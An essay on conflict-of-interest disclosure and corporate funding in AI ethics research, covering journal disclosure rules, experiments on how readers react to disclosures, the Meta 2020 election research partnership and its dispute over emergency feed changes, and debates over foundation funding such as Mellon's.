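Disclosure rules are fairly recent even in the sciences. A study published in 2001 found that only 16% of general science and medical journals had adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, according to a history on the American Association of University Professors' website. The leading general journals now all have one, but they differ in how far back authors must disclose conflicts. The period is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*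 (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026).

A philosopher who left a job at Google in December 2024 and has had no tie to a company since would have to disclose the job in a paper for *Nature* until December 2027, for *PNAS* until December 2028 and for *Science* until December 2029. In the middle of 2028 she could leave it out of a paper for *Nature* but would have to disclose it in the other two journals, although its effect on her thinking would be the same.

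Springer asks authors to disclose interests from the three years before they began the work, not the three years before submission. For an author who spent two years on a paper, the period would reach back five years from submission. Springer also asks for older interests if a reader could reasonably think they influenced the work. This is the most useful part of the rule, because a fellowship can set a scholar's research topics for much longer than three years.

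The NeurIPS conference introduced a financial disclosure statement for papers in 2020. Authors must declare the paper's funding and related financial interests outside it, covering the 36 months before submission. They leave the statement out of the version that anonymous reviewers read and add it to the final paper. The 2025 instructions kept both requirements. FAccT adopted its own disclosure rule in 2022.

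O'Connor and Callender overstate slightly when they call philosophy's disclosure norms "basically non-existent". *Philosophy of Science*, a leading journal in their own specialty, has a detailed rule, set out in Cambridge University Press' *Publishing ethics*. Authors must disclose all restricted research funding from the past 36 months, whether or not it paid for the paper. Funding is restricted if its source limits how the researcher may use it. Authors must report unrestricted money and other relationships only if someone might reasonably consider them relevant.

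The distinction between restricted and unrestricted money produces odd results in AI ethics. An author with a three-year grant from Amazon for work on hiring software would always have to declare it, even in a paper on quantum mechanics. Facebook's gift to the institute in Munich, which came "without further specifications", would presumably count as unrestricted. If the gift paid for a particular paper, the author would have to say so in a funding statement. But if it had paid the author's salary two years earlier, and the new paper was on something else, the author would have to judge whether the gift was relevant. The journal tells authors to disclose when in doubt, but that doesn't help when an author is sure the money is irrelevant.

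Philosophy journals also differ on when authors should declare their funding. Most of them review papers anonymously, and a funding statement can reveal who wrote a paper. *Philosophy of Science* shows the declarations to its editors but hides them from anonymous reviewers until publication. In its *Publication Ethics and Policies*, the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* tells authors not to disclose funding until it has accepted their paper. The *Philosophy of Science* policy seems better because it keeps reviewing anonymous and still lets an editor avoid sending a Google-funded paper to a reviewer who consults for Google.

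Lin asked whether the rules should cover reviewers and editors, who decide what appears in print. Many journals' rules already do. Philosophy and the Mind Sciences' *Publication Ethics* asks authors, editors and reviewers to report their conflicts of interest, and JESP requires editors and referees to withdraw from papers where they have one. But journals usually don't publish editors' declarations, so readers cannot tell whether an editor made one.

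The broadest proposal comes from the International Science Council (2025), whose members include around 250 scientific organisations. In October 2025 it recommended that researchers disclose "the extent" of their support, which suggests amounts as well as names. It wants this disclosure in articles, presentations and websites, and wherever people may take the researchers to be speaking as experts. Universities, learned societies and funders would share the responsibility, so that disclosure doesn't depend on each author's memory and honesty. The recommendations cover money from governments and charities as well as companies.

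Naming the amount would make a difference because most of the journal rules described above let an author write "funded by OpenAI" whether the company paid for a flight or a laboratory. Extending disclosure to hearings and interviews would also matter, because many more legislators hear philosophers there than read the footnotes of journal articles.

Competition lawyers have tried something similar. The Academic Society for Competition Law (ASCOLA) has updated its 2018 disclosure policy, which now offers guidance on interviews and social media. The policy also encourages members to ask conference organisers for a round of disclosures before the papers begin. Two members of the committee that drafted it, Magali Eben and Giorgio Monti, discussed it with Andy Shi of ProMarket, a publication based at the University of Chicago, and all three began the interview with their own disclosures.

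These rules work only if authors follow them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied high-profile social media research and found that fewer than half of the papers with ties their journals would want disclosed had disclosed them. The figure may differ in AI ethics, but it shows that a leading journal can have a clear policy and still fail to get the information.

### How people respond to a disclosure

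Defenders of disclosure assume that readers who learn of a payment will trust the work less, and by roughly the right amount. Experiments in other fields only partly support this assumption.

The best-known experiment suggests that disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had students guess the value of the coins in jars. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. Others, the advisers, could examine it closely and then suggested a figure to an estimator. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, the advisers also earned more if the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, the advisers earned more if the estimator guessed high, and the estimators knew this in only one of those groups.

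Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators discounted the advice more when the conflict was disclosed, guessing about $6 below it instead of about $3. But disclosure raised the advice by more than this extra discount, so estimators guessed about $18 instead of $17, which left them worse off and the advisers better off.

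Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel that a warning has released them from the duty to be fair. Williams's *Dangers of Disclosure* reports that the editors of the medical journal *PLoS Medicine* later warned that disclosure might make bias worse. One of them, Jocalyn Clark, added that relying on disclosure "leaves the real question of the conflict of interest unaddressed".

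The coin experiment does not apply directly to scholars. The advisers' pay rose with every dollar they added to a stranger's guess, and they had no reputation to lose or reviewers to satisfy. A professor with an Anthropic grant does not earn more each time a reader agrees with her. The estimators' difficulty seems more likely to carry over. They knew the advice was biased but not by how much, and the reader of a funding statement is in the same position.

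Scholars can also refuse the money, which the advisers in the 2005 study could not do. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and found that disclosure made them more likely to avoid it. This may be the most encouraging result for O'Connor and Callender. A philosopher who would have to disclose a consulting job in every paper might decide the fee isn't worth it.

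Doctors do react to funding statements. In a randomised study published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs to 503 specialists in internal medicine, 269 of whom replied. The researchers varied whether a trial was well designed, and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health, or mentioned no funder.

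The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But they also thought less of a trial when the summary said a company had funded it. Compared with naming no funder, this cut by about 37% the odds that a doctor would rate the trial as more rigorous, and by about 32% the odds that they would be more willing to prescribe the drug. The effect was similar for strong and weak trials.

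The doctors acted on the disclosure statements but didn't use them to separate good work from bad. The funding effect in medicine justifies some general suspicion, but AI ethics has no comparable measurement that readers could use to judge how suspicious to be. Penalizing all disclosed funding alike also gives an honest author a reason not to disclose it, so it is important that journals check the statements they receive.

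Research on economists suggests that experts in a scholar's own field may be the least suspicious readers. According to Shi, Barrios and co-authors sent short descriptions of potentially conflicted papers to experts and to members of the American public. Knowing of the conflict reduced trust least among experts in the paper's own field, more among experts in other fields, and most among the public. Barrios and co-authors suggest that people find it hard to believe their colleagues are biased. Shi, who disclosed that one of the co-authors is his boss, proposed that specialists may think they can judge the argument for themselves. Monti added that specialists may know the author and trust the author's record.

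Eben said she is more suspicious in her own field because she can often guess who has funding they haven't mentioned. She and Monti both wanted further research before anyone settled on an explanation. If the pattern holds in AI ethics, disclosure will have less effect on the specialists who review papers and edit journals than on outsiders such as legislators and reporters. That would be another reason to disclose funding in interviews and testimony.

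In philosophy, it also isn't obvious what a reader should discount. Kumar imagines someone who reads a sound argument about AI but cannot endorse the conclusion because the author has a grant from Anthropic. That would be silly, but Kumar explains why disclosure is still useful. A funded philosopher may raise some questions and neglect others, or give weak objections plenty of space and deal with a strong one in two sentences. The grant is not a reason to reject the premises, but knowing about it gives a reader reason to look for missing objections.

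### Counting the ties

Disclosure would also let people count industry ties without searching researchers' websites, as Abdalla and Abdalla had to. If every AI ethics paper carried a complete disclosure statement, anyone could work out what share had company support, which companies paid, and whether the share was rising.

Such a count would help show whether stronger measures are necessary. Monti, who edits a law journal, opposes rejecting papers over their funding and sees few submissions that worry him. He would change his mind if journals began to fill with privately funded papers that all took one position. Eben doubts that anyone could set a fair rule for discounting funded work, because nobody can reliably measure how much to discount it. Editors could notice the pattern Monti describes only if authors had declared their funding.

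Researchers also need a complete record of disclosure statements to compare the topics of funded and unfunded papers. If company-funded ethicists mostly studied how to reduce errors in face recognition, and unfunded ones mostly studied whether the police should use it, the difference would suggest agenda bias. It would not prove it, since companies may simply support people who already work on the topics they like.

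### Studies that do not exist

Disclosure can't supply research that nobody has paid for or published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned a number of key accounts. Readers could see where the paper's authors worked. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study in which a measure against hate speech failed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the bans were the company's first attempt or the first that appeared to work, and even a perfect conflict-of-interest statement would not have told them.

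Disclosure has the same limit in university research. Monti's impression is that companies readily pay for work arguing that competition authorities regulate too much, or should gather more evidence before they act, but not for work on how to regulate better. He does not present this as a finding, and it concerns competition law. If something similar is true of AI, full disclosure by every funded author would still leave studies on better regulation in need of funding.

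## The view that partnership with companies is worth its risks

Defenders of partnership think missing studies are a bigger problem than undisclosed payments. If only the company has data on what its product does, and public funders have little money for the subject, turning the company down may mean no outsider does the research. A study with some risk of bias seems better than no outside study, as long as the researchers negotiate good terms.

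Defenders of these partnerships argue that outsiders can't study a working system without data and access from its owner, that public funding is too small, that findings reach products sooner when the company takes part, and that a contract can protect researchers' independence. The fullest test of these claims comes from social media research, outside AI ethics, where academics worked with Facebook staff to study the 2020 US election.

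### Access, money and practical effect

Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, "leapt at" the chance to use data from Facebook and Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) explain in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that earlier studies of what people see on social media mostly used Twitter, which only 23% of the US public used, or asked people to remember what they had seen. With Facebook's help, they could measure what all its active adult US users saw.

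Joshua Tucker of New York University, who co-led the academic team, and his colleague Jenny Allen argue more generally that a real-world experiment on the effects of a platform's features usually requires the platform's cooperation, which companies rarely give (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, 2025).

But "usually" allows for exceptions. Tucker and Allen were commenting on an experiment in *Science* that reordered people's feeds independently of the platform and changed their affective polarization, or how much they dislike the other political side. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thought this directly challenged one of the Facebook studies, but both results could be right because the two experiments changed different things about the feed. Outsiders can evidently do more than defenders of partnership sometimes suggest,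 though they still cannot get platform-wide records this way.

Money is a strong argument for partnership, and some of the best figures for it come from critics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta, Facebook's parent company, spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. US federal grants for research on misinformation came to $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since much of Meta's budget presumably goes on building products, but a single study can still cost more than most academics could raise. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues offered people $150 to stay off a platform for six weeks, or $25 to stay off for one. For the 35,442 people in the main analysis, those payments alone could have reached about $2 million, roughly a tenth of what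 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation planned to spend on their whole fairness programme.

The third claim is that companies act sooner on research they have helped to produce. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept this in principle, and it is one attraction of projects such as the audit of Pymetrics's hiring software, which academics carried out with the company's cooperation. The election project is less encouraging. Facebook (2020) promised only to consider the results along with other advice. Rules meant to protect the research from interference also kept Meta's executives from using it quickly, because they could not see the first findings until a few weeks before publication, almost three years after the election. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who observed the project, told Justin Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023) that the delay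 made major changes before the 2024 election less likely.

### How the terms can protect researchers

If a public funder reviews the proposals, as the National Science Foundation did for Amazon, the company cannot reward friendly applicants, though it may still help set the range of topics. If several companies contribute to a pooled fund, researchers depend less on any one of them. Mohamed Abdalla suggested a central body of this kind for elite universities. But a pooled fund cannot supply data, because each company controls the data on its own products.

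Other protections apply once a project has begun. In the election project, Facebook gave up any veto over publication. It could review drafts and remove confidential or personally identifiable information, but it could not reject a paper because of its findings. Facebook therefore could not give an academic the kind of order that Timnit Gebru says she received at Google.

Whether a partnership is worth its risks depends largely on what counts as confidential. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another study from the project, the researchers had planned to report how many minutes a day people spent on the platforms. Meta regards those figures as sensitive business information, so they had to report usage relative to the average. This did little harm to a study of advertising, but it would matter much more in a study of overuse.

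Researchers who pre-register a study file a dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data. The plan later becomes public, so readers can check whether the researchers dropped an awkward result or changed a test. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that researchers often depart from their plans, and note that one paper from the election project disclosed three dozen departures. That count may overstate the problem, because careful researchers list trivial changes too. The list for the advertising study, for example, includes labelling mistakes in draft figures. The more serious weakness is that the plan binds only the researchers, and a platform does not have to announce what it will do to its product during the study.

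An outside observer can notice pressure that doesn't show in a paper. Wagner sat in on 350 online meetings, held 41 interviews with members of the two teams, and read emails, drafts and journal reviews. He could see whether Meta's staff tried to change a conclusion, but not what they knew and chose not to mention.

### The 2020 election studies

Facebook announced the project in August 2020 but did not choose the academics. Tucker and Talia Stroud, of the University of Texas at Austin, selected 15 others. Both chaired committees at Social Science One, which arranges academic access to Facebook's data, and they drew largely on people already involved with that organisation. Wagner said one could argue that Meta had already vetted these people.

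The academics proposed the questions, but the project had to concern the effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 US election. The two teams settled on political knowledge and misinformation, polarization, participation, and attitudes to democratic institutions. Meta then reviewed the designs for legal, privacy and practical problems. Some academics wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarization or help people to believe true things, and to test them on users. Meta refused, but it let the researchers turn existing features down or off.

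Meta held the raw data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees to get such data, but this team took no pay because it wanted no financial tie to Meta. Instead, the researchers checked code, watched Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen and, where possible, repeated the work on data stripped of identifying details. To stay financially independent, they gave up some of the access that was the main reason for the partnership.

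Meta paid for the research, including recruitment, surveys and payments to participants. The academics and their universities received nothing for taking part, although some academics have disclosed other benefits, such as a research grant from a related company or hospitality at a Meta event. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and text of each paper.

The first four papers appeared in July 2023, three in *Science* and one in *Nature*. For the *Nature* paper, Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months from late September 2020. Facebook showed half of them fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% for the other half. These users also saw less uncivil language. But the researchers found no detectable effect on any of eight planned measures of political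 attitudes, including affective polarization. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people.

Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* that showing users posts in reverse chronological order, instead of the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm, had no significant effect on polarization but increased the amount of untrustworthy content they saw. In a second experiment, removing reshared posts reduced people's knowledge of the news without significantly changing their political attitudes. Another paper found that liberals and conservatives on Facebook saw largely different political news.

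These findings do not rule out that Facebook affects politics. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that a three-month study cannot show the effects of years of use, and that showing people more like-minded posts might do harm even if showing them fewer does no good. Wagner added that researchers are probably least likely to find a reduction in polarization during an election campaign.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues criticise the statistics too. In the 2024 study, people who left Facebook may have become less likely to vote for Trump. The result would have been statistically significant on its own (p = 0.015), but it was not after Allcott and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested (q = 0.076, against a threshold of 0.05). Meta's researchers made no such correction when they reported that Facebook increased turnout. This double standard is a fair complaint about the wider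 literature but not about the 2024 study, because a correction is good practice when a study tests many outcomes, and Allcott and colleagues had committed to it in advance. They also mentioned the possible effect on Trump's vote in their abstract.

The contract didn't cover how Meta described the results. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond the papers, and said no serious researcher believed social media was the only cause. Meta had wanted to publish the statement before the papers came out, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected.

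### "Independence by permission"

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others. He called the arrangement "independence by permission", because the academics were independent only where Meta allowed them to be. According to Times Higher Education, academics who took part also said the data were valuable but warned against using the same model again.

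One of Wagner's examples concerns data on who was connected to whom. Researchers working on one *Science* paper asked for the data, and Meta refused. After the journal had accepted the paper, an academic said it was a pity they hadn't had the data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used it. When the academic pointed out the earlier refusal, the Meta researcher said that another team on the project was working with a different kind of network data. This may have been a misunderstanding, but former Meta employees had told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything more. An outsider who doesn't know what data exist may never ask the right question.

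Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. This made practical sense because experiments are quicker to analyse and editors at leading journals like them, and the academics agreed. As a result, the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarization, while a broader study of how information moves through the platform was left until later.

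Wagner's account only partly supports the fourth claim about partnership. The contract protected the findings, and nothing he describes suggests that Meta made anyone change a conclusion. But Meta limited the project to one country and one election, ruled out new features, and decided which data the academics could use. A company can control which questions researchers can ask even when their results are honest, and this is one way agenda bias can arise.

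### The dispute over the news feed

A more damaging problem emerged in September 2024, when Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed around the election. These "break-glass" measures, as the company called them, were meant to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report them in their paper on the chronological feed, although that experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

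The changes matter because the experiment was meant to compare the chronological feed with the normal algorithm, but an emergency version was running for part of the time. Suppose 10% of the news people see in a chronological feed is untrustworthy, compared with 8% under the normal algorithm and 6% under the emergency one. An experiment during the emergency would find that the algorithm cuts untrustworthy news by 40%, when it normally cuts it by only 20%.

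The real figures are close to these. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other. The drop also began on 3 November, so it overlapped with only a little over half the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge both limits and claim only that the changes may explain a considerable part of the original result.

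The editors of *Science* published an editorial with the criticism, *Context matters in social media* (2024), by Thorp and Vinson, because they wanted to attach a more prominent caution to the original conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the episode to putting air filters on factories only while someone is measuring their pollution. The comparison describes the effect on the measurement well, but it also implies a motive that nobody has shown. Meta had an obvious reason to limit misinformation after a contested election, whether or not academics were watching. Bagchi and colleagues are more careful, saying only that a company could conceivably change its algorithm to look better if it knew researchers were studying it.

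Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caution was reasonable, but readers could not have learned from it that the system changed during the experiment. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two other academics from the project, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), strongly rejected a related charge, that the team had let industry control the coding of variables to help absolve the platforms. They agreed, however, that companies have too much power over access to data.

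The critics responded in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. They have a point about the classifiers, because the whole experiment by Nyhan and colleagues depended on an internal Facebook program's estimates of whether each user was liberal or conservative. But Nyhan and colleagues disclosed this and tested whether their results depended on how they drew the line between the two groups, so "control" seems too strong a word.

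Defending the project for Meta the year before the dispute, Clegg said that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" and that the company could not restrict their findings. Even if both statements are true, they don't address the objection from Bagchi and colleagues, because Meta changed one side of the comparison without interfering with what anyone wrote about it.

### Access required by law

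Wagner wants the law to give researchers access to data without a company's permission, as do Bagchi and colleagues. The European Union has gone furthest toward this with Article 40 of its 2022 Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request public and non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines. The research must concern risks to democratic processes, fundamental rights or public health, or the spread of illegal content.

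The detailed rules arrived only in July 2025. Researchers apply through an official portal and must disclose their funding, conflicts of interest and plans for handling the data. National regulators oversee the process. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) expected the first decisions in late February 2026, so the paper covers the preparations but not the outcome of the requests. They helped with a pilot programme for the law and strongly support it. One of them also co-wrote the criticism of the Facebook feed study.

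Even these supporters expected trouble. In meetings with them, some platforms proposed that researchers state hypotheses and let the company test them, which would again make researchers' independence depend on the company's permission. Other platforms hinted at legal action. Researchers also still don't know what data a platform has, a problem the election team had with its network data. They often need data to win a grant, but without a grant they may not have the time or legal help to obtain the data. Pierri and colleagues found no dedicated funding to solve this problem, so the law does little to weaken the defenders' argument about money.

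A legal right to data also cannot guarantee that the data are complete. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall an earlier Facebook release through Social Science One, for which researchers waited almost two years. Researchers had already written several papers when they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Facebook had identified. There was no sign that Facebook had done this deliberately, but outsiders had no other source to check the figures against. Article 40 also gives researchers only data and does not let them change what people see, so a team that wanted to repeat the 2020 experiments would still need the platform's cooperation or a way to alter the feed from outside.

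The Act leaves another gap for research on AI. Pierri and colleagues argue that language models such as ChatGPT meet the Act's criteria, because millions of Europeans use them and they could influence elections, and call the failure to cover these models a "regulatory blind spot". When they wrote, a researcher who wanted internal data on a chatbot still had to ask the company that made it.

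## The view that other pressures bias the field more

The philosopher Victor Kumar thinks company money is a minor danger to the independence of AI ethics research. In his view, academics already have strong reasons to find fault with AI, and these bias the field far more than a few grants from Google or OpenAI. Critics of company funding, supporters of disclosure and defenders of partnership mostly treat company money as the main danger.

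### Kumar's argument

Kumar claims that most AI ethics is critical of AI. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* he lists subjects on which philosophers have written extensively, including algorithmic bias, mass surveillance, manipulation, the exploitation of workers and artificial companions. He attributes this critical slant partly to professional incentives. He argues that journals are far more likely to publish an article that criticises AI than one that commends it, and that philosophers win grants largely by describing ethical problems that need more research. Academics also have a personal stake, he says, because they have had to redesign their courses in response to AI-generated essays, and because AI may make their expertise less valuable and lower their status. He repeats the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about AI is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Kumar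 concludes that a few company-funded enthusiasts "hardly skew the literature" and keep it from being even more lopsided.

Kumar gives no figures for any of this, but a journal editor who commented on the essay reported seeing nearly a dozen submissions that read like AI writing. The largest group of them argued that relying on AI damages our knowledge in some way. This fits Kumar's account if chatbots copy what a field usually publishes, but a dozen papers are not much evidence.

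Even a careful count of critical papers would not show that the field is biased. Road safety researchers write mostly about crashes, but that is not evidence that they are prejudiced against cars. Kumar accepts that whether philosophers criticise AI too much depends on how harmful it is.

The personal explanation also covers only part of the field. A lecturer whose students cheat with chatbots has a motive to dislike chatbots, but little motive to criticise face recognition or the risk scores that courts use. Researchers were criticising both before ChatGPT existed.

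Professional incentives are a more general explanation, and Kumar calls them a conflict of interest. That seems fair, since a career that depends on finding problems could well make someone's judgement less reliable. But disclosing this incentive would not help readers tell one author from another, because nearly everyone who publishes in AI ethics has it.

### Königs on the field's negativity

Kumar takes the point about incentives from Peter Königs, a philosopher at TU Dortmund. In *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics* (2025), Königs argues that the way the field works would make it gloomy about AI whatever AI was like.

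Most philosophers try to answer open questions, such as what justice is or whether we have free will, but AI ethicists mainly comment on new technologies. By an unwritten rule, they can't simply report that a technology is good. Königs imagines a paper arguing that ChatGPT promotes educational justice because it gives everyone cheap learning materials. He thinks reviewers would find the paper odd even if its claim were true, though they readily accept papers about harms that everyone else has missed. AI ethicists also can't stay silent, because they need publications and grants to keep their careers, so they will mostly publish complaints.

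Königs allows for exceptions, since ethicists also propose solutions, write replies that play down a supposed problem, and discuss questions such as whether a machine could be a friend. But proposing a solution assumes that the problem exists, and replies usually attract less attention.

He draws two conclusions, which need different evidence. One is that the field is one-sided. He compares it to a traveller who comes back from England and talks only about the weather, the price of London hotels and the state of the railways. Everything she says may be true, but her listeners will get the wrong idea of the country. Agenda bias of this kind can arise without company money.

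He also concludes that ethicists exaggerate the problems they do discuss. They may see problems everywhere because finding problems is their main skill. They may defend a worry more strongly than the evidence allows because it helps their careers. And optimists may avoid the field, which would leave fewer people to correct the rest. This last effect doesn't require anyone to change their mind, and neither does a company's funding of researchers who already agree with it.

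Königs gives two examples of worries that may be exaggerated. The first is that doctors can't explain how a medical AI system reached its diagnosis. Human doctors often can't explain their own diagnoses either, and he thinks the most important question is whether the treatment works. He also doubts that autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame for a wrongful death, since a commander who deploys an unpredictable weapon is responsible for doing so. Many ethicists would dispute both examples, as Königs expects, and he says his argument doesn't depend on them.

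Königs acknowledges that his evidence is indirect. He compares the field with psychology, where researchers had reason to distrust published findings because journals rewarded striking results and many of those results failed when other scientists repeated the experiments. In AI ethics, he can point only to similar publishing incentives. He cites a survey of the field that describes it almost entirely in terms of problems, and quotes papers that introduce their topic as one more harm that others have overlooked. He doesn't count papers or compare rejection rates, and he calls the rule against positive papers speculative.

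Königs thinks ethicists should be less sure that AI is bad overall, but should still judge each argument about a particular harm on its merits. Similarly, a doctor who learns that she has been awake for 36 hours should recheck her diagnosis, but shouldn't assume it is wrong. He also suggests that ethicists bring AI developers into their projects as an outside check. This would create the ties that Abdalla and Abdalla want to cut, so a remedy for one alleged bias could worsen the other.

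### Whether a funded minority matters

In the comments on O'Connor and Callender's post, Callender replied to Kumar that biased work can do a lot of harm even when it is a small part of the literature. Public and non-profit funders paid for most of the research that linked smoking to lung cancer, but the tobacco companies' strategy still worked. In the climate debate, the physicist Fred Singer and a handful of others had an enormous effect. Politicians, local commissions and reporters used industry-funded work far out of proportion to its share of the research.

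Kumar replied that he had been responding to the idea that company-funded research is flooding the field. He thought O'Connor and Callender had suggested this by writing that technology companies sponsor a lot of the research. He repeated that professional and social incentives distort the field more than company funding does, and in the opposite direction. He called the demand for disclosure "correct but misleading".

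This does not really answer Callender. If a legislator hears from one philosopher with a company grant and one without, the fact that 90% of the journal articles are critical makes little difference. However, Callender's examples come from tobacco and climate science, and he gave no case in which company-funded AI ethics had the same effect. Another commenter, Marc Champagne, suggested that many people will defend AI for free. If so, companies may not need to pay philosophers to do it, and ending corporate funding would change less than Callender hopes.

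Neither Kumar nor Callender has measured the things they disagree about. Nobody in this exchange reported what share of AI ethics papers are critical, or showed that journals reject favourable papers of equal quality. Editors could test for such a bias by sending reviewers two versions of a paper that differ only in whether the author finds a harm or a benefit. Kumar also assumes that company-funded authors are more favourable to AI than their colleagues, and Callender's argument requires that legislators and reporters pay special attention to company-funded authors. Both ideas are plausible, but neither philosopher offered data from AI ethics.

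### The Mellon Foundation

Kumar thinks the letter's argument applies "far more forcefully to Mellon than to Google". The Andrew W. Mellon Foundation is the largest private funder of the arts and humanities in the United States. According to HistPhil (2023), other large foundations stopped funding the humanities over the past few decades, and Mellon became one of the few outside funders to which scholars could reliably apply.

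The journalist and academic Tyler Austin Harper (2026), in *The Plot Against the Humanities*, argued that Mellon has used this position to politicise research. An extract in Leiter's *The Mellon Foundation's campaign to destroy the humanities?* (2026) compares Mellon's $540 million in grants in 2024 with the $78 million grant budget of the National Endowment for the Humanities, the federal funder. The comparison overstates Mellon's influence on scholarship, because the foundation also funds things like jazz and monuments. According to a study cited in RealClearEducation's *How Foundation Money Reshaped Sarah Lawrence College* (2026), its disclosed funding for the humanities, arts and social sciences was more than $160 million in 2023, which is still about twice the federal figure.

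Mellon has been open about its priorities. In June 2020, it announced that it was "prioritizing social justice in all of its grantmaking" (Mellon Foundation's *Mellon Announces Transformation of its Strategic Direction* (2020)). That month it also raised its planned giving for the year from $300 million to $500 million (Mellon Foundation's *Additional $200M Grantmaking Commitment to Arts and Humanities Nonprofits* (2020)). In 2022 it gave 12 colleges more than $16.1 million for courses that would show how the humanities bear on social justice (Mellon Foundation's *New Initiative Supports Liberal Arts Colleges Providing Social Justice-Oriented Offerings* (2022)). An open call announced in 2023 accepted proposals in three categories, none of which would easily have fit work in logic: cultures of US democracy, environmental justice, and social justice within academic disciplines.

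Professors told Harper that they had shifted their work toward race in order to win grants. One said that a foundation official had coached his team on rewriting a rejected proposal, according to a summary by the blogger Joanne Jacobs.

Elizabeth Alexander, Mellon's president, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2020 that there was "no social-justice litmus test" and that the foundation was not cutting off the people it had supported before. In *Opening Up the Arts and Humanities for All Americans*, Alexander (2026) wrote that funders used to favour a few institutions and a narrow set of topics, and that Mellon had widened the range. In August 2026 Philip Brian Harper, who directs Mellon's higher education programme, wrote that many critics "mistake transformation for decline". A writer in City Journal (2026) who has criticised Mellon all year objected that every grant Harper mentioned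 dealt with some demographic identity.

In *Did The Atlantic's Anti-Woke Bias Spoil its Analysis of Humanities Funding Death?* (2026), a former president of the Modern Language Association, whom Tyler Austin Harper had interviewed, defended Mellon's coaching of applicants, arguing that officials at government science agencies routinely advise applicants too and that a scholar who takes up a new theme at a funder's suggestion may end up with a better project. Both points are true, but the same defense covers a professor who changes topic after talking with Google. Anyone who thinks Google's steering is harmful needs to explain why Mellon's is not, or object to both.

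The same reply disputes Harper's claim that all 45 winners of a 2025 dissertation fellowship were working on identity or on social or environmental justice. It lists some of their dissertation titles, including one on natural disasters and the state in precolonial Panjab and another on housing in tropical cities. Counting how many AI ethics papers are "negative" would lead to similar disputes.

None of these critics examined AI ethics, so their evidence shows how a foundation can steer scholars but not that Mellon has steered this field. Mellon also asks for topics more than for conclusions, though a call for work on social justice will mostly attract people who already share the foundation's outlook. Kumar acknowledges a grant from the John Templeton Foundation, another private funder, for his own essay. He says Mellon money makes research less credible even when the research is sound, so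 he should explain why Templeton money does not.

He acknowledges that the open letter asks for disclosure of all outside funding, including Mellon's, but doubts that disclosure would have much effect in Mellon's case. He writes that telling academic colleagues about a grant from a progressive foundation is "like telling the choir that you're funded by the church".

### Philanthropy and catastrophic risk

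O'Connor and Callender name Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, among the private funders that gave money to philosophy before the discipline had rules for it. Some people accuse such funders of shifting attention from the harms AI does today to the chance that a future system causes a catastrophe. Public Seminar (2024) calls the focus on far-off consequences a form of ethics washing and "largely a distraction" from existing threats to rights and fairness.

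Public Seminar's complaint is about priorities, and supporting a complaint about money would take further evidence. Some people who study catastrophic risk might otherwise have studied biased hiring software, but others might have gone into physics or banking. In the second case, philanthropy enlarged the field without drawing anyone away from research on present harms, although it could still have changed what reporters and legislators heard about.

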